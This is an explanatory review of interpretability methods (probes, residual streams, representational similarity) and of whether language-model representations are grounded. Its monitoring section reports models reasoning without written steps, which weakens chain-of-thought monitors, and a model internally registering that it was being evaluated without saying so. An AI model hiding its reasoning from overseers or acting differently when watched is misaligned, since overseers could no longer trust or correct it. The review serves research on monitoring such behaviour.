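# Measuring internal representations in language models, and whether they are grounded

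## What is measured, and what the measurement is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and it produces longer text by repeating that step. Between input and prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Developers choose the program's design and training procedure, but not these numbers, and they usually do not know what the numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers measure the numbers to find out what a model represents, such as whether some of them vary with the location of a city or the truth of a claim.

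Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowledge of a network's mechanisms should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. They say researchers can either take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or start from a human concept and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it. The second approach is quicker, but it may find only a correspondence.

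### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model given the fragment "Paris is the capital of" first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its fixed vocabulary. This example treats each word as one token, which gives five tokens. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This starting vector, called the embedding, depends only on the token, so "Paris" gets the same embedding whether the sentence is about France, Texas or the Trojan War.

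The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that a head computes a "query" from the current token and "keys" from the earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's "value" the head adds to the current vector. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It combines what attention has collected and adds associated information from the weights, the numbers fixed in training. In the fragment, the vector at "of" starts with no information about France. Beckmann and Queloz cite strong evidence that facts about a subject typically enter at the subject's own position. On that account, a feed-forward layer adds something like "in France" to the vector at "Paris", and an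 attention head in a later layer carries it to "of".

Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. If h(0) is the starting vector and u(1), u(2) and u(3) are the updates from the first three layers, the stream after layer three is

h(3) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + u(3)

and so on up the stack. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the residual stream is also the only channel between layers and between positions, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. Anything that early layers pass on to later ones has to go through it, which is why so many measurements start there.

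After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The model uses the final position because attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, so "of" is the only one of the five tokens with access to the whole fragment. If the model predicts correctly, "France" gets the highest score. Researchers can also apply the matrix to the stream at a middle layer to get a provisional prediction. Beckmann and Queloz report that successive layers mostly refine this prediction and rarely overturn it.

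The numbers in the residual stream are activations. The model computes them anew for every input, while its weights stay fixed. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so five tokens produce about 655,000 activations, counting the stream once per layer. An individual activation need not mean anything by itself.

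### Directions and subspaces

If a model had only two numbers per token, each activation vector would be an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper to a point on it. A direction is a line through the centre, such as one sloping up and to the right. To read an activation along that direction, we drop a perpendicular from the point to the line and measure how far from the centre it lands. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For the activation (4, −3), the reading is 0 because its arrow is at a right angle to the line. A property such as "is in France" could be encoded along this direction, and someone who looked at the two numbers one at a time would miss it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many properties in this way. It is a working assumption with a good deal of evidence, though models encode some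 information in other ways.

A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few directions. A line through the centre of a page is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the centre of a room is a two-dimensional one. Latitude and longitude need two directions, so a map of the world fits in a two-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, which leaves 4,094 dimensions for everything else.

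A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model may have far more properties to keep apart. Models get round this limit by using directions that overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) measured how tightly directions are packed in a small transformer it calls TaxiGPT, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan's street grid. The model has a separate direction for each of 4,516 intersections in a stream of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among those directions. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other direction averages about 48 degrees. At that angle, a signal for one intersection also registers as a signal for the other at about two thirds of the strength. This is called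 interference, and it can cause the model to make mistakes.

### Four questions about Paris

Suppose a model completes a fragment containing the word "Paris" with "France", and a researcher can compute the city's approximate location, 49° north and 2° east, from the model's activations at "Paris". Saying that the model knows where Paris is combines four claims: that the location can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses it, that the internal state is about the actual city, and that the model will reliably answer questions about where Paris is. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for the next.

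To show that location is decodable, a researcher trains a probe, a small and usually linear model that maps activations to coordinates, and tests it on cities outside its training set. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the models of the day, with the largest doing best. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes on two models of under two billion parameters and could draw recognisable maps from the output. But their prompt was "The latitude and longitude of [city] is", which cues the information they were looking for. A probe trained to minimise ordinary squared error jumbled the cities of China and Japan together, while one trained on distance over the globe separated the two countries. More complex, non-linear probes did better still. So the map depends partly on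 the prompt and the probe, and a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing.

The researchers also built the probe themselves and trained it on the true coordinates, and nothing so far shows that the language model ever performs the same calculation. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. Chen and colleagues calculated how each activation would have to shift to bring the probe's estimate closer to the city's true position, shifted it that way and let the model continue. Its prediction of geographic words, such as the city's country, improved, and it got worse when they shifted the activations the other way. This is evidence that the model uses the encoded location, but it is not conclusive, because an edit that moves "Paris" towards the right coordinates may also strengthen the association with "French", which could by itself account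 for the better answer. If the output had stayed the same, the location would have been decodable but unused, at least for that task.

Showing that a model uses an internal state does not settle what the state is about. Liétard and colleagues suggested that geographic knowledge can come from higher-order co-occurrence, meaning that words appear in similar contexts. "Paris" and "Lille" appear near the same words because the cities share a country and a railway line. The internal state could therefore be about the city or about how the word is used. Beckmann and Queloz present the sceptical argument that any system that compresses text efficiently will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so a correlate of Paris is only to be expected. They answer with a stricter test from recent philosophical work, which says that a state represents something only if it helps cause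 the relevant behaviour and this causal role explains why the behaviour succeeds.

The main example is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic. The direction responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present in the input. When researchers set the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that changing the activation changes what the model writes about the bridge, but someone who doubts that the writing is about the bridge at all has no strong reason to change their mind.

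A model can use an accurate internal map and still be unreliable, as TaxiGPT shows. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, got a tangle that looked little like Manhattan, and concluded that the model had not recovered the true map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's internals and found an accurate map that it uses to choose its turns. On long trips unlike those in its training, a probe could still read off the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy, yet the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. That share rose to 25.6% when the experimenters kept forcing it onto detours. Vafa and colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusion about the map from the poor routes, but anyone who predicted the routes from the map alone would also have been wrong. TaxiGPT is a tiny model of a closed world, so its error rates do not carry over to a commercial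 chatbot, but a chatbot that accurately represents where Paris is could give bad directions for a similar reason.

### The grounding problem

Whether an internal state is about anything outside the model is an old question in cognitive science, which Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A computer program handles symbols by their form, and a dictionary defines symbols using other symbols. A person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could look up entry after entry without learning what any word stands for. Something other than another symbol has to connect words to things. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as this person, since it can connect "Paris" to "Seine", "France" and "49° north", but these are all more text. Many current models also take in images, but it remains unsettled whether a picture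 of a bridge supplies the missing connection. Grounding is whatever supplies that connection, and philosophers disagree over whether it requires perception, the right causal history, successful use or membership of a community of speakers.

Software companies use "grounded" in a more modest sense, calling an answer grounded if the documents supplied with the question support it. If a user gives a chatbot a travel brochure that places Paris in Belgium and asks which country Paris is in, the answer "Belgium" is grounded and "France" is not. One can check this by comparing the answer with the documents, without looking inside the model, so even a very good score does not help answer Harnad's question.

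### Why the measurements matter now, and who can make them

Until recently, people who oversaw AI systems could rely heavily on what the systems wrote. Many models produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer or act, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. This works as long as the difficult steps appear in the text. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

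*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model AISI had tested before it managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are for a person, not how long the model took. A separate forum analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put the figure at 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks, with wide error bars because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. The same analysts had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

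The developers see the same trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale up. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic gives this as a reason to develop "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations, alongside "black-box" monitoring, which uses only outputs and written reasoning. When a model solves a problem without writing out the steps, researchers have to look for them mainly in its activations.

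Not everyone can examine a model's internal representations, because what a person can measure depends on their access to the model. A deployed model, meaning one that serves real users, usually runs on the provider's own computers.

| | Weights and activations | Next-token scores | Written reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | In full | Yes, within its privacy rules |
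| Outside auditor | Only if the provider agrees | Only if the provider or the service allows it | Depends on the agreement | Yes, sometimes with safeguards off |
| User | No | A few, on some services | Sometimes, in full or as a summary | Their own conversations |

Measuring a model's activations can give an auditor evidence that the transcripts lack. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activation vectors into English descriptions. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, though it had written nothing of the kind. The paper supports this finding with independent methods.

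Auditors may get other things that users do not. For the cyberattack tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI used versions with cyber safeguards turned off, and it notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The next-token scores are an intermediate case. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats them as more accessible than the residual stream, and they reveal some internal information to people who cannot see the rest.

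Models with downloadable weights are the exception to the table, since anyone with the hardware can run one and record every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models. An outsider who wants to repeat the measurement on Claude still needs Anthropic's permission.

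## Probes: predicting a property from activations

Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

The best-known probes of language models produced a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether models trained on text learn only superficial statistics or something that reflects the real world. They trained probes to predict places and dates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models with downloadable weights. The probes scored well, and researchers have since debated what such scores show.

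### How to build one

Gurnee and Tegmark started with the names of 39,585 places, labeled with latitude and longitude, and 37,539 historical figures, labeled with year of death. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token for every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three models, this gives 4,096 numbers per name at each layer. For each layer, the places form a table A with 39,585 rows and 4,096 columns, and their coordinates form a table Y with the same number of rows and two columns.

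They set some of the rows aside for testing and fitted the probe to the rest by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, AW. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavy it is. Without a penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights for each coordinate could fit accidents of the training places. The problem has an exact solution,

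W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Each column of W is a direction in activation space. To predict a city's latitude, one reads its activation along the first column, in the same way as along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example.

The usual score is R², calculated on the held-out rows:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that predicts the average location for every place scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0.

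The Llama-2 probes predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and year of death with 0.79 and 0.84. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Scores for places within New York City were much lower, at 0.22 to 0.36, probably because most of those places are obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a non-linear probe with 256 hidden units, which improved the scores for world places and historical figures by 0.02 at most, so a linear probe recovers nearly as much as the non-linear one. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues had done, also made little difference, so the cue is evidently unnecessary for these larger models.

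For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a place is in Europe, the standard choice is logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a direction and b a constant, both fitted to labelled examples. Researchers then report accuracy or AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

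Some studies skip the fitting and subtract one average from another:

v = (average activation of the positive examples) − (average activation of the negative examples)

They then measure new activations along v. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski et al., 2026) applies a similar method to text embeddings sold online, which give customers one vector per text and no other access to the model. The paper takes a few early and a few late presidential speeches, subtracts one group's vectors from the other's, and ranks the remaining speeches along the resulting axis. The ranking recovers a meaningful chronological order. The probe is unlikely to have learned this order itself from so few labelled examples, but the order could still come from each period's vocabulary.

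### How much of the score comes from the probe

A high score alone doesn't show how much of the computation needed to predict the property happens in the probe rather than in the model. Alain and Bengio point out that a network's layers can't add information about its input and can only make that information easier to use. For example, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain the same information as the displayed picture, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily in the picture. A powerful enough probe could in principle extract almost any property of the input from the early layers, and we would then learn more about the probe than about the model.

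Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an older language model, and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might be an adverb throughout. Nothing in the model corresponds to these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

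selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any table of words and tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe kept nearly all of its accuracy on the real task and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

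Selectivity can also reverse comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because word identity is easier to predict from its activations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as a basic check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises it because a control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal model for the task only memorises each word's label. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words, and misses other ways a probe can go wrong.

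The map of the world shows one of them. Each place appears in the dataset only once, so a probe trained on random coordinates could not predict them for places it had not seen. The control score would be close to zero, so the selectivity would look excellent. Gurnee and Tegmark were instead worried that the model might have a separate direction for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Japan", and no map. The probe could then give the France direction a weight of 46, roughly the latitude of the middle of France, the Japan direction a weight of 36, and so on for every other country. The result would be a good map, but all of its geometry would have come from the probe's training labels.

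Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by holding out whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give a share of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was held out. The probe tended to position a held-out country correctly relative to the others, but not at its actual coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, and accepted that a hierarchy of groups, such as regions containing countries, could produce the same result.

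The examples used to build a direction can matter as much as the type of probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested directions meant to show whether a model is treating a prompt as a test. Researchers build these directions by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, put them around the same tasks, and paired them to get 36 directions. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts gave a correlation of −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed over whether larger models score higher, and both results fall within the range Noël got by rewording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8%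 of the variance in the scores. A direction with no information about evaluation also recovered a good part of the published scores, because the test items and the ordinary requests looked different on the surface.

### Static word vectors as a baseline

To check whether word associations alone could explain a probe's score, one can run the same probe on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this with the places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark used, replacing the Llama-2 activations with static embeddings and averaging the vectors for names of several words. This procedure doesn't process context or word order, so any score the probe gets can be achieved with fixed associations.

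The averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on which embeddings Barenholtz used. These scores are well below Llama-2's. But an averaged name represents a place poorly, because the vector for "Paris" mixes the capital of France with every other Paris in the text. Barenholtz therefore also tried static entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it shares links with. These did much better. The table covers the places and people that have an entity vector. In it, r is the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average, so it measures how well a probe orders places within a country.

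| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | r within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
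| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

Word vectors can contain information about a place's coordinates because usage varies from place to place. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of the names of eastern, western and southern places. Names in the east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names in the west to "ucla" and "purdue", and names in the south to "dengue" and "madagascar". Together, these words predict longitude and latitude fairly well, although none of them states a coordinate.

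Llama-2-7B still has a clear advantage. Half of its predictions are within about 760 km of the correct location, compared with about 2,450 km for the entity vectors. Pythia, a smaller model, also has a lower median error than the entity vectors, although their R² is almost the same. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent lower it a lot. Pythia's predictions must therefore be close more often than those from the entity vectors, but further off when they miss.

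Most of the advantage in R², however, comes from getting the country right. Barenholtz calculated the R² obtained by predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country. It is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 probes. An R² of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that a model represents location in more detail than one position per country. The table shows that every probe does poorly within countries.

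One of his further tests was more favorable to the language model. He removed from the Llama-2 activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. But a new probe fitted to what was left ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe may have picked up little of this because almost all the variation it had to fit was between countries. When he also removed what the static vectors could account for, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2-7B's activations contain some geographic information below the level of countries, most of which is not a linear copy of word associations, although R² hardly reflects it.

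A predictor that knows each person's century gets an R² of 1.00 on dates after rounding, since the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Barenholtz counts placing people in the right century as coarse sorting too. But centuries, unlike countries, have an order, so sorting people into them already recovers much of the timeline. The entity vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B on dates, at 0.80 against 0.82, so Llama's score on dates is weaker evidence than its score on places.

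All of these scores come from random splits, in which the probe was trained on other places on the same continent. Barenholtz also held out each continent in turn, and every probe did worse than a constant guess of the held-out places' average coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees, close to halfway around the globe. If the model had a single straight axis for longitude, a probe trained on four continents should also work on the fifth. The result is good evidence against such an axis, but not against every kind of map, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be badly wrong about another part. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved surfaces to places in the United States, and curves to the release dates of songs, books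 and films, in Llama-2-7B's activations.

When he held out blocks of history, the language models still did slightly better than the static vectors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, both too low to produce a good timeline, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy, even on new items, cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. That seems right, and it applies to the original either-or question, because a score that a table of word statistics can nearly match cannot settle whether a model has gone beyond word statistics. He does not conclude that language models have no internal map. He notes that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage, since they already separate the right Paris from other places of that name and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. They also exist for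 only 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and these are easier for every method. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and bigger models might do better on the missing continents. Averaging, however, discards word order and so understates what associations can do.

### The same test on pain and emotion

Probes also provide part of the evidence for claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 control sentences about other things, including fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. In each of 25 open models, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They then removed the directions along which the control sentences vary most, so that the result would not just reflect a large difference unrelated to pain. On held-out sentences, the resulting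 direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

Barenholtz repeated the procedure with averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had tried lists of keywords, reached 0.73 at best, and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. The word-vector results show that this conclusion was premature, because a sentence can avoid every obvious pain word and still use words that often appear near them. With word vectors, as with the language models, sentences about injuries that explicitly do not hurt also score well below sentences about pain.

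Language models do better than word vectors when the control is intense but pleasant. Word vectors separate pain from thrilling experiences only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the direction in activations separates the two in all 25 language models. Tagliabue and colleagues also report that adding the direction to the residual stream changes what models write and choose. Word vectors cannot serve as a baseline for that effect, so these experiments need to be judged as interventions.

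Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories about characters who feel a given emotion. A language model wrote the stories under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that someone else had generated with the same instructions for 12 emotions. Using averaged word vectors, he distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. He got 0.75 to 0.80 with no training stories, using only the static vector of the emotion's name. A story about despair can omit the word "despair" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a departing wife, so the ban on naming the emotion does not show that the direction represents a concept rather than a vocabulary. Because the two sets of stories differ, these numbers do not show how much better Claude's activations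 would do.

### Why a random network can pass

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raise the more general problem that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The outputs of an untrained network are like a large collection of random wavy curves, each a function of some hidden quantity z. A weighted sum of these curves can approximate almost any smooth curve, including the straight line that gives back z itself. Fitting a linear probe means choosing these weights.

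The mathematical version says how many random features it takes. To recover k properties with a mean squared error of at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ k K² C² / (ε δ)

features, where K limits the size of each feature and C measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. The number is finite for any property that is smooth enough. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a linear probe on a random network was already close to an R² of 1 at a width of about 100, and by then its score no longer distinguished that network from a trained one.

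Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction backwards. Instead of predicting the properties z from the activations f, one fits weights W and a constant μ that predict the activations from the properties, and asks how much of the variance they explain:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here E stands for the average over inputs. Suppose k properties each have a variance of 1 and lie alongside M other directions that have nothing to do with them, each with variance s². The forward probe recovers the properties perfectly, but the reverse score is only

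k / (k + s²M)

When latitude and longitude take up two directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream (k = 2), 4,094 other directions remain (M = 4,094). If all the directions vary equally, the reverse score, for predicting activations from the coordinates, is 2/4,096, or about 0.05%.

The experiments on real networks used image models. Probes on the main one, DINOv3, predicted where people and animals were in cartoon scenes. The forward score was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for an untrained copy of the network with a well-chosen ridge penalty. The reverse scores were proportionally further apart, at 0.18 and 0.02. Twelve position coordinates can explain at most as much of the variance in the activations as the network's twelve strongest directions do. On one of the two sets of scenes, DINOv3 reached 35% of that ceiling and the untrained copy reached 5%. Training clearly increased the share of the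 variance that position explained, though most of the variance still came from other things.

A low reverse score is not necessarily a fault, because a general-purpose model has to represent much more than the one property a researcher has chosen. Among the three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best forward score and the worst reverse score. The measure also undervalues properties that a model encodes along a curve or in superposition, and both kinds of encoding matter for language models.

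There is another reason not to apply the argument too directly to language models. A random network can draw on an object's position because it is visible in the picture, but the letters in "Paris" don't show where the city is. An untrained language model could pick up hints from shared parts of names, such as "San" or "-ville", but it would have no other information about the location of a city that the probe was not trained on. The Llama-2 probes must therefore be relying on something the model learned. The random-feature argument still puts in doubt whether the model arranges places by latitude and longitude or the probe assembles those coordinates from a mixture of other facts. Kutluozen and colleagues say that their measures would apply to language models unchanged, but they have not tried them on the place and date probes. The closest result to a reverse score for Llama-2 is a by-product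 of Barenholtz's work, which found that the country alone accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the model's activations for place names.

### Rebuilding the activations from known features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses the backward direction to compare how strongly different properties shape the activations. Ordinary probe accuracies are unsuitable for this because they come from different tasks with different numbers of possible answers. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, a probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which property shapes the activations more.

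Their encoding probe takes all the known features together, such as speaker, speech sound, grammar and word, and reconstructs the activations from them by ridge regression. The score is the share of variance it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

They then leave out one set of features, fit the probe again and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise shows what that set contributes beyond all the others. In wav2vec2, leaving out the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, although the accuracies might suggest the opposite. In a version retrained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still pick out speech sounds in the top layers, even though those sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

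The method can also separate properties that tend to occur together. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may only be recognising words. Shen and colleagues gave their probe both grammatical features and static word embeddings and tested it on BERT, an older text model. Removing the word embeddings worsened the probe's results more, but removing the grammatical features also worsened them, so BERT's grammatical information does not come only from the identity of the words.

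As far as these studies show, nobody has yet done this for the map. A test could reconstruct the activations for place names from country, language, type of place, and latitude and longitude, then repeat the reconstruction without the coordinates. If the unexplained variance rose, the coordinates would be contributing something that the country does not. Barenholtz's results within countries suggest that it would rise, though perhaps not by much. The result would depend on how richly each feature was described, since a detailed description of countries leaves less for the coordinates to explain. The method only observes the activations, so it cannot show what the model does with them.

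### What a high score establishes

A high score on held-out items shows that a particular type of probe can decode a property from a particular layer, for items like those in its training set. For Llama-2-7B, it shows that the activations for a place name contain enough information to locate most places to within roughly a country. This is a finding about the model, because the name does not contain that information and the static baselines are much less precise. The score does not show that the model has an axis for latitude, and the probe's failure on continents missing from its training set suggests that the model has no such axis, at least in a simple linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their scores do not imply that the model uses the information, which takes an intervention to test.

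How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Showing that a model uses an internal map takes much more evidence than an R² of 0.91. But Shen and colleagues give privacy as an example where all that matters is whether the information can be decoded. If a probe can identify a speaker from a speech model's activations, anyone who obtains those activations could use one to do the same, even if the model never uses that information.

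## Comparing the geometry of different models

A probe needs labels, such as the true coordinates of each city, and tests only for the labelled property. Researchers can do without labels by comparing two models. They run the same items through both and check whether items that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

The usual measures compare the relations between items in one model with the relations between the same items in another, because the models' vectors don't correspond number by number. One model may have 4,096 numbers per token and another 1,024. Even two networks of the same design will use different directions for the same property if their training started from different random weights.

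### Three measures

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. To compare two models, researchers compute the distance between every pair of items in each model, then correlate the two lists of distances. They often correlate ranks instead of raw distances, in which case a score of 1 means both models put the pairs in the same order, from closest to furthest apart.

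Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let X be the table of the first model's activations, with one row per item and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

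CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One gets the same numerator by computing the dot product of every pair of items in each model, multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. CKA is therefore high when the two tables of dot products have large entries in the same places. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Rotating all of a model's activations, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along one direction can change it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures that stretching also leaves unchanged can't distinguish between models once there are at least as many independent dimensions as items. With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, such a measure could give every model the same score.

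The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores distances altogether. For each item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and averages the share they have in common:

score = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

### Four cities by hand

Suppose two models each represent each city with a single number. Model A puts Lille at 0, Paris at 3, Tokyo at 7 and Osaka at 9. Model B puts Paris at 0, Lille at 2, Osaka at 6 and Tokyo at 9.

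| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris–Lille | 3 | 2 |
| Tokyo–Osaka | 2 | 3 |
| Paris–Tokyo | 4 | 9 |
| Paris–Osaka | 6 | 6 |
| Lille–Tokyo | 7 | 7 |
| Lille–Osaka | 9 | 4 |

In both models, Paris and Lille are each other's nearest neighbour, and so are Tokyo and Osaka. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour score is therefore 1, the maximum.

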